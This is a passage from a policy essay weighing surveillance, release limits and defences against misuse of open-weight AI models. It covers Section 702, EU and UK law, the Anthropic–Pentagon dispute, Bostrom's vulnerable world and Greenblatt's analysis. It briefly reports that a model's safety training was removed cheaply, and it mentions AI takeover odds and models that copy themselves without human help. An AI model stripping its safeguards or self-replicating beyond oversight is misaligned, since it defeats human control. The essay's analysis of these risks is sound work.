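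The government wanted Congress to renew the law before Democrats took control of both chambers in January. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026) criticised this plan in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. In late November the two chambers were still negotiating the defence bill. The Senate had already refused, by 52 votes to 47, to take up a House version that would have extended Section 702 to April 2029 with more internal checks but no warrant requirement.

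Much of the dispute is about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for an American's messages. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency lawyer, argues that agencies should not have to ask again to use information they have lawfully collected, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Critics reply that no judge considered the American's rights. A federal appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in the same case in 2024 gave support to the critics, but the surveillance court has rejected their argument, as Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* recounts.

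A warrant rule would probably not have kept investigators from discovering Najibullah Zazi's plot against the New York subway, because the National Security Agency was watching his foreign contact and did not have to search for Zazi by name. The rule would matter more if the FBI had a vague tip about an American and wanted to see whether he had foreign contacts. Congress could allow an exception for emergencies. The rule would protect only Americans' communications, not those of foreign users of American services.

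### Proportionality in Europe

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that interferes with someone's private life needs a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim. The interference must also be proportionate, meaning that its benefit justifies the intrusion and no milder measure would be enough. In Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom (2021), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to Britain's bulk interception of communications, which Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013.

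The court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats, but it required safeguards that grow stricter as officials go from collecting messages to selecting and reading them. An independent body must approve the operation at the outset, and others must be able to supervise and review it afterwards. Britain's earlier law failed for three main reasons: ministers authorised interception without independent approval, their warrants did not describe the types of search term, and analysts could use terms linked to a named person without prior internal approval. The court also found too little protection for journalists' sources.

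Britain had already replaced that law with the 2016 act and its Judicial Commissioners, so the litigation confirmed that bulk interception needed better supervision but did not end it. Under the test, a government would have to show what AI-assisted screening adds to narrower methods such as checking DNA orders. That would be difficult without a credible estimate of how many plotters the screening would catch.

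The European Union's top court has ruled that a government facing a serious threat to national security may order phone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic data for a limited time. Governments may not order this to fight ordinary crime.

### Predicting offenders

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, such as their job, movements or finances. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of a suspect's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

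Software that flags a DNA order because its sequence resembles a dangerous virus is probably outside the ban, because it evaluates the order and not the customer's character. A program that gave every biology graduate a terrorism score based on their age, travel and spending would be close to what the act forbids. Many systems could fall between these two, because the ban covers only scores based "solely" on profiling. A police force might add one weak fact about a person's conduct and argue that its score no longer rested on profiling alone.

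The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An intelligence agency could therefore build a scoring system that an ordinary police force could not. The act would apply if police later used that system for law enforcement, but an outsider would have trouble finding out. Human-rights and data-protection law can still constrain intelligence agencies, though with many exceptions.

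Britain has no equivalent ban. In 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether police and other official data could improve predictions of which offenders would kill. The ministry described the project as research. Critics feared that the predictions would reflect years of uneven policing.

Police leaders think further legislation could do harm. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, argued in June 2026 that police would fail if they had to wait for a new law for every new technology, Computer Weekly reported. The High Court had recently dismissed a challenge to his force's use of live facial recognition. But the Home Office had acknowledged that an ordinary person would need to read four pieces of legislation, as well as police guidance and other documents, to understand the rules on the technology. A single law could limit what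 police may use such tools for and how often the tools may err, without naming each new product.

### Can running a model or keeping its answers be a crime?

Police can act before an attack happens. Under American law, someone who intends to commit a crime and takes a substantial step towards it is guilty of an attempt. A jury convicted Khalid Aldawsari, whose chemical order had alarmed a supplier, of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, even though he had not finished building a bomb. A plotter's conversations with an AI model could help prove intent, but they would rarely count as a substantial step on their own.

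Federal law also makes it a crime to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to possess a type or amount that has no peaceful justification. Prosecutors can therefore act once a person has the material, even if they know little about the person's plans. The law on instructions is narrower, making it a crime to teach somebody to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the learner does.

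The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what the government can ban. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court held that advocacy of violence is protected unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Technical instructions raise different questions, but a ban on privately reading or keeping them would face a serious challenge. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. Some appeals courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but people cannot read billions of weights that way.

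British law goes much further. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, without a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors do not have to prove any terrorist purpose. The House of Lords upheld this strict reading in R v G (2009), the case of a mentally ill prisoner who had gathered such material to provoke his guards.

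A saved answer that explains how to make a weapon could clearly fall under section 58. Treating the model itself as a record of such information would be harder to justify, since nearly everyone who downloads a model could then need an excuse. The judges in R v G limited the offence to material that by its nature raises a suspicion of terrorist use. A general-purpose model, even without its safeguards, does not obviously fit that description.

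The case of Axel Rudakubana shows the strength of these laws and a gap in them. He murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England, in July 2024. Police then found ricin and an al-Qaeda manual in his possession, and he pleaded guilty to offences involving both. Either discovery would have justified an arrest before the attack. But prosecutors could not use the offence of preparing terrorism, which carries a life sentence, because they had no evidence that he was advancing an ideological cause. In 2025 Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, recommended a new offence of preparing to kill two or more people, whatever the motive.

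Hall also tested the law by making a chatbot that imitated Osama bin Laden. This broke no British law, according to Quinn, a writer for the technology site DIGIT. Hall thinks that creating a model to encourage terrorism would be an offence, but that the link between developers' conduct and a terrorist crime will usually be "impossible to prove".

Britain has taken a more direct approach to abuse imagery. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to possess, create or supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. Ministers later added a provision allowing approved developers and child-protection groups to test models. In the United States, the Anderegg ruling suggests that a similar offence could face constitutional objections if it covered private use at home.

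The British offence works because it forbids a specific purpose. An image model trained to produce abuse images has little other use. Removing a language model's refusals, by contrast, changes how it answers questions about medicine, fiction and computer security as well as weapons. RUSI cites a test in which Palisade Research, an American non-profit, removed the safety training from a small Llama model in about five minutes for under a dollar. A ban on such alterations would make offenders of many hobbyists and researchers, and police would struggle to detect most of them.

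An offence based on purpose would be fairer. Parliament could make it a crime to adapt a model specifically to help make biological weapons, or to possess an altered model with intent to cause mass harm. British law similarly makes it an offence to make or obtain a hacking tool intending it to be used for a crime. Police would still need evidence of intent, so the new offence would add little to the existing law on attempt and preparation, but it might let them intervene a few weeks earlier.

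### What have these powers done to ordinary people?

Surveillance can deter people from reading about legitimate subjects. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell by roughly 20% to 30% after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller fall in Google searches for terms that users thought might get them into trouble. Declining news interest might explain part of either change, and neither study measured what people failed to learn. But if AI companies reported questions about toxins to the police, a biologist with an innocent question could reasonably become more cautious.

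Errors can be hard to escape because police keep old records. In February 2026, news reports described the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, over a burglary he had no part in. Facial recognition had matched him to a photograph that Thames Valley Police took five years earlier, when officers detained him but never charged him, according to Computer Weekly. The match could not have happened if the force had deleted the photograph. Successive biometrics commissioners had warned that police were illegally keeping millions of custody images, but audits had not solved the problem.

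Lawsuits have sometimes achieved more. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a black man, after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. Officers handcuffed him in front of his family. In a 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to stop arresting people based on a facial recognition match alone. The settlement came four years after the arrest and applies only in Detroit.

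Powers that governments justify by terrorism often spread to lesser crimes. After the September 11 attacks, Congress expanded the use of warrants that let officers search a home and tell the owner later. EFF found that 51 of about 11,000 requests for these warrants in the 2013 financial year concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. The use of Section 702 has also spread to narcotics and cybersecurity, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). Fighting those crimes may be worthwhile, but legislators accepted the intrusion to fight terrorism.

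Some uses of surveillance had little to do with crime. In a 2022 opinion, the surveillance court found that the FBI had improperly searched Section 702 data more than 278,000 times, according to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that favours a warrant rule. These included searches for racial-justice protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2025 the Trump administration reportedly used AI to review foreign students' social-media accounts for its "Catch and Revoke" visa programme, according to Privacy International. Britain's reviewer of laws against hostile states warns in the UK government's *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* that some powers reach well into politics, journalism and protest.

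Tighter rules can reverse this spread. In 2008 Poole council in southern England used surveillance powers to follow a family it suspected of lying about where they lived to get a school place. A tribunal ruled the surveillance unlawful in 2010, and Parliament then required councils to get a magistrate's approval and barred them from using covert surveillance for most minor offences. FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. About half of that fall came before Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law in 2024, so the bureau's own reforms account for part of it. These figures do not measure how many searches were justified.

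Secrecy weakens other safeguards. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints against Britain's intelligence agencies ruled that MI5 had held people's data unlawfully for years. MI5 had failed to tell the officials who approved its warrants about serious problems with how it stored and deleted the data. Independent approval protects people much less when the judge has incomplete information. Privacy International complains that Britain also exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules on AI. After Anderson's *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) backed a lighter regime for some large sets of personal data, Parliament relaxed the rules for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

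### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Governments once needed many officials to watch many people, and AI removes that practical limit on state power. Concern about mass surveillance was part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded that the company permit all lawful uses.

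Defense officials replied that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance of Americans, which they said was already illegal, and that a private company should not decide how the military used its tools. Amodei argued that the law had not kept up, because agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

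On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which could keep military contractors from using its products in defense work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures and found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation by the Defense Department under another law.

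OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. After public criticism, it announced an added clause that barred deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. Such a clause can be stricter than the law, but the public cannot easily check whether an agency obeys it, and the company and the agency can change it without a vote in Congress.

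Both sides had a point about who should decide, since voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives but had not approved the mass analysis of purchased data either. A company's refusal is a weak safeguard when capable open-weight models are available, because an agency can run one on its own machines and remove its refusals. Only a law that restricts the surveillance itself, whichever model an agency uses, would fix this weakness.

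## Should governments police users, restrict releases or build defences?

Governments could respond to dangerous open-weight models by watching people more closely, limiting what developers publish, or making attacks less harmful. Surveillance could in principle detect a plotter who works alone at home, but it would take years to build and could do enormous harm if misused. Limits on release mostly delay the danger. Defences work whichever model an attacker uses, though the best ones against disease take longer to build than open models take to catch up with closed ones.

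| Strategy | What it could prevent | How soon | Main cost | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching everyone | Plots by people who work alone with common materials | Many years | Privacy, and the risk that an abusive government takes over the system | Some plotters get through, and the surveillance remains |
| Limiting releases | Wider access to abilities that no open model has yet | Days for an order to a domestic company, years for an agreement with other countries | Less research, competition and control for users | Copies spread for good |
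| Building defences | Much of the damage, whoever causes it | Weeks for a software fix, years for vaccines and hospitals | Public money, even if no attack comes | People suffer harm, but other defences may limit it |

### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the strongest case for intrusive policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

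His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the world will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No global institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
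- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Righetti's estimate assumes far smaller epidemics, averaging 2.5 million deaths. Many more attacks of that kind would be terrible, but they would not make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

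To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined case, secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery and some would publish it. Controls on materials would fail because glass and batteries are everywhere. Hundreds of people, each acting alone, might each destroy a city out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity.

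A technology can also be a black ball if it is harder to use but more destructive. Bostrom compares two weapons that five semi-skilled people could each make in a year. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably fall within a few years if it were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release. Open-weight models could lead to that collapse only if they helped people make a pathogen far worse than the influenza virus in Righetti's main scenario.

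Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of would-be attackers would help much. He suggests that halving it might cut this type of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Halving the number of attackers moves it down 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), which makes devastation about five percentage points less likely. Halving the number of attempts halves the risk in the formula given earlier, because that formula counts successful attacks and doesn't measure the chance that there are enough of them to devastate civilisation.

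Bostrom concludes that the only general protection against such technologies is policing good enough to stop almost every attempt. In his illustration, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police. The cameras would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens, so encryption would not hide someone running a model at home. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year.

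Governments could not build such a system in the days or weeks after someone discovered a black ball, so Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving it largely unused. He acknowledges that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", since an oppressive government could later switch the system on. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it might reduce the danger, though he does not say how likely this is to work.

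Bostrom does not recommend the tags. He treats his hypothesis as an open question and gives no overall verdict on surveillance, whose drawbacks he considers well known. He argues that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for stronger preventive policing, which people have to weigh against everything else. He suggests starting with more limited measures, such as tracking important laboratory equipment, vetting people who work in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of letting anybody buy a synthesizer. But he warns that these would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily.

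### Would surveillance make the world safer?

Even if some technology would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it, as Nick Bostrom fears, surveillance might not reduce the total risk. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that governments have come closest to causing destruction on the scale that worries Bostrom. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. A government able to watch everyone would have reasons to crush dissent, suppress inventions that threatened its position, and develop dangerous weapons and AI of its own. It might also fail to prevent disasters. Tabarrok points out that most states subsidise cars and fossil fuels despite the harm they cause.

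*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a tentative essay, adds that worldwide surveillance makes permanent totalitarian government more likely. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* defends Bostrom, noting that he discusses these dangers himself and does not claim to remedy everything. Tabarrok's criticism is also mainly about a single world government. A national system would be less extreme, but the FBI's improper searches for protesters and political donors show that officials can misuse much weaker powers.

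Police using surveillance would also make mistakes. Bostrom thinks that if attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The screening system in the earlier example flagged at least 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. Cameras would provide much better evidence than purchase records, so they might lead police to flag fewer innocent people for every plotter. But police watching a biologist at work could have as much trouble as Anthropic's investigators in telling medical research from weapons work.

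Harsh surveillance could create more attackers. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule turns some people against humanity, so surveillance that drifted toward totalitarianism could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. His main example is weak evidence because it comes from a novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a character helps aliens invade after Red Guards kill her father. By Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the number of such people would also raise the chance of devastation only slightly. But for attacks on the scale Righetti studied, twice as many attempts would mean about twice the risk.

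Ćirković proposes the less intrusive measures of mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones and drawing radicalised people away from violence. He presents these as additions to Bostrom's proposals and accepts that something like the tags could be necessary if the world were unlucky enough. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is more sceptical that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

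Tabarrok prefers technological antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immunity could make bioterrorism much less dangerous without surveillance. He argues that faster progress would shorten the gap between a danger and its antidote. If a dangerous technology were due in ten years and its antidote in 20, doubling the speed of progress would cut the gap from ten years to five. But the danger would also arrive five years earlier, and an attacker might need only a few months. His argument also assumes that every danger has an antidote.

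Tabarrok agrees that a moderate increase in the policing of risky technologies could bring easy gains. This is close to the limited measures Bostrom would start with, but they disagree about whether such measures will always be enough.

### When would chokepoints stop being enough?

Controls on materials and services work as long as a plot has to pass through them, leaves time for a response, and would not be so destructive that a single failure was intolerable. They could stop being enough in any of these situations:

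- **Common materials.** Attackers could use things that are in every home or shop, or make the controlled ones themselves. Cheap machines that made long stretches of DNA without any check would bring biology closer to this point.
- **Too little time.** The plotter could finish before a supplier had reported an order and the police had acted on it.
- **Extreme damage.** If five people a year could each succeed unless stopped, and controls stopped 95% of them, there would be one successful attack every four years on average. A country could survive that if each attack killed dozens of people, but not if each killed a large share of its population.

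Surveillance might not work where chokepoints failed. Bostrom notes that its success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether police can distinguish them from lawful activity. If someone could make a weapon in an afternoon by steps that looked like cooking, a camera would record the crime but not prevent it. The case for watching everyone is therefore strongest for a fairly narrow set of dangers whose materials are common but whose preparations are slow and distinctive.

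Biology does not seem to have reached this point, because attackers still need supplies and equipment that other people can control. Hacking comes closer, but nobody has shown that an ordinary intrusion could cause deaths on the scale Bostrom describes, and defenders can monitor the target's network instead of every computer user.

### Testing, staged access and export controls

Limits on release can delay the public's access to a new ability. The least restrictive limit is a test that developers must pass before they publish a model's weights. Testers would have to remove the model's safeguards and add tools such as web search, because an attacker could do both. The review by Paskov and colleagues found that few developers do anything like this voluntarily.

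A test reduces risk only if someone can act on a bad result. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published it, but neither could have made the Chinese company wait. Even so, software companies and health agencies can learn from an early result what to prepare for.

Staged access would let a developer learn more about a model before publishing its weights, which cannot be undone. The developer could first give the model to selected defenders, then sell access through its own service, and publish the weights only if several months of use revealed no serious danger. During the first two stages, it could still fix the safeguards or switch the model off. But researchers and small companies that need the weights would have to wait, and the developer might lose customers to a rival that published at once.

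Governments can also use export controls. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026), Joe Khawam argues that these controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only "at the right chokepoints". The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models itself. The Next Web describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips.

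Once a model is public, governments can still restrict advanced chips and the companies that host models. Restricting chips makes it harder for a foreign company to train the next frontier model or serve it to millions of people, but does little to stop someone who runs a small model on a laptop or rents a few chips for a week. Restricting hosts would affect more ordinary users, but those users could turn to providers abroad.

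These rules can also mainly restrict people who pose little threat. Tabarrok's example is laser enrichment, a cheaper way to enrich uranium for either power stations or bombs. An international ban would probably stop companies such as GE and Hitachi, but not North Korea. The Next Web similarly argues that restricting one capable AI model takes the capability away from people who follow the rules. If Anthropic was right that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the government was worried about, the Fable 5 order achieved little while it lasted. The argument is weaker when the restricted model is clearly ahead of every alternative, because even determined attackers then cannot get the same help elsewhere.

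### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry's campaign to the debut of Kimi K3, which came close to American frontier models. On 24 July, 25 organisations signed the first version of an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter had 77 signatories when Amodei replied three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. By 3 August it had more than 270, as listed in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

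The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and cannot easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they think a ban would be the wrong response because, if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to find weaknesses and practise responding to attacks. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to fund computing power for researchers, build shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions".

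In Anthropic's reply, Amodei wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open weights. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest concern was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression, whether or not it published the weights. His second concern was misuse by hackers or makers of biological weapons.

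Amodei proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers), and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The signatories also want targeted action against unlawful copying, though they stress that distillation has many legitimate uses.

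Part of the disagreement is about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model. The letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants to test for danger before release. Waiting for actual harm is more reasonable with closed models, which the developer can withdraw, than with open-weight models, whose copies will already have spread. But the signatories have reason to fear vague rules that would let officials block a release on suspicion and protect established companies. Published tests with fixed thresholds would address much of that concern.

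They also disagree about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The letter draws on the history of open-source software, where many people can find a flaw and a fix can reach every user. It does not discuss biological weapons. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He has not shown that any model can do this, and says testing should settle the question. Both could be right if openness helps defenders against hackers but not against disease.

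Besides Nvidia, the signatories include inference providers such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which make money by hosting open models. OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed, also signed. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questions whether such companies' support is genuine. Anthropic would gain from rules that held back Chinese competitors.

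*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that Anthropic's concern about China is about American policy rather than safety, since the company sells its own models to the US government for defence. It adds that the break-in at Hugging Face did not involve open weights. The break-in is a good reason not to treat closed models as safe, but it does not show that open models are safer.

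### Foreign developers and copies already published

An American testing law could bind American developers and inference providers, but not Moonshot in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese government taking part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because biological weapons made with AI would threaten China too. That shared interest is plausible, but it doesn't settle who would run the tests or whether each country would trust the other's results.

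Restrictions can affect only models that are not yet public, and the benefit of withholding one lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model. Greenblatt estimates that an open model good enough to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year. On that estimate, withholding such a model for six months would prevent 50,000 expected deaths if nobody else released an equivalent, but only about 8,000 if a foreign competitor did so after one month. With GovAI's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year, a one-month delay would prevent 1,000.

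Even a short delay could therefore help a good deal, but only if the model had this ability. Restricting a model no better than those already available would bring no such benefit.

### Greenblatt's case for tolerating some releases

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt thinks that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would probably do more good than harm, even though he expects many deaths. He thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because outside researchers could study and retrain the models freely and the public would learn sooner what AI can do.

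Without that benefit, he thinks the releases would do more harm than good. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year amount to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that publishing the weights, rather than just selling access, would add that much to the economy.

His conclusion depends heavily on how likely he thinks a disaster is. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, a year of open release that caused 100,000 deaths would be worth it if it reduced the larger danger by one part in 16,000. Someone who thought the larger danger was a thousand times smaller would need a reduction of about 6%, which is much harder to believe.

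Even a tiny benefit is not guaranteed. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thinks would probably be bad. If this outweighed the gains in safety research, the releases would increase both risks. One reader objected that safety researchers had worked mainly with small open models and barely used the largest ones. If that is still true, developers could keep the most dangerous models closed without hindering research much. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to move to somewhat larger models.

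He does not campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood". He also thinks it would be wrong for a company to decide on one alone, without an impartial body. Several changes could turn him against them:

- Models could greatly speed up AI research, for example by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast.
- Models could become able to copy themselves and keep operating without human help.
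- Models could speed up research on new biological weapons, as well as helping amateurs with known ones. He is less certain about this case.
- Closed-model companies could give safety researchers much better access, leaving less reason to publish the weights.

Greenblatt wants developers who publish such models to filter out virology data first, which he guesses might cut the risk by half or two-thirds. He also wants them to campaign for better screening of DNA orders. He thinks good screening could remove most of the risk from amateurs, but not the risk from models that can help with advanced weapons research.

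### Using the months before open models catch up

If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, defenders can use the best closed models to prepare for what attackers will soon have. This fits Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies where possible and speed up the ones that protect against them.

The method is easiest to apply to software. A company gives defenders early access to a model that is good at finding flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The defenders find flaws, the software's makers write fixes, and users install them. Suppose an open model matches the closed one 180 days after defenders get access. If finding the flaws takes 45 days, fixing them 45 and installing the fixes 60, the work is finished 30 days before the open model arrives. But a hospital that needs a year to install the fixes on its equipment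 would remain exposed for 275 days after the open model arrived.

Installing fixes may therefore deserve more public money than finding flaws. Small hospitals and water companies often have few security staff, and a better AI model will not replace an old machine for them. Early access also has to reach the right people without too many obstacles. Hugging Face had trouble with closed models' safeguards during its investigation, which supports the signatories' claim that defenders need models they control.

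A few months can help in biology too, but mainly with small tasks. DNA suppliers could update their screening software after researchers find a weakness, as they did following the Microsoft-led test. Larger defences take years, so governments would have to start on them before a test showed they were urgent. Bostrom recommends outbreak monitoring, stronger public health services and better air filtration, and Tabarrok adds vaccines and protective equipment.

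These measures have two advantages over surveillance and release limits. They do not require anyone to identify the attacker, and they help against natural outbreaks. The second advantage makes their cost easier to justify, because the money is not wasted if nobody attacks. But they usually limit an outbreak rather than prevent it, so some people may die before the response takes effect.

The lag could also shrink, though governments might be able to lengthen it. Amodei says distillation helps Chinese developers stay within a few months of the American frontier, so action against it might give defenders more time, as might controls on chips. If these measures added three months to the lag in the hospital example, the hospital would be exposed for about 185 days instead of 275. The hospital would still be safer if it replaced the equipment sooner.

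### What would be left for the police?

Under universal surveillance, police would have to respond to alerts quickly enough to interrupt an attack, and independent inspectors would have to watch the police. In a world of 8 billion people, even one false alert per person every ten years would produce more than 2 million false alerts a day. Officers would have to check these on top of handling ordinary crime.

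Limits on release would give investigators new targets, such as chip smugglers, thieves of unpublished weights, and companies that use fraudulent accounts to copy closed models. Investigators would still have to deal with people who misused older open models. A plotter might also already know enough to do without a model, as the suspected sender of the anthrax letters did.

Strong defences would leave the police with fewer successful attacks to investigate, but a failed attacker could try again. Software fixes and vaccines do not identify who broke into a system or released a virus, so the authorities would still have to follow up reports from suppliers and relatives, preserve evidence and arrest the people responsible. This requires scientists who can judge a strange DNA order, officers who can visit the customer, and a clear agreement about which agency acts first. A government could arrange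 these within months and would need them under any of the three strategies.
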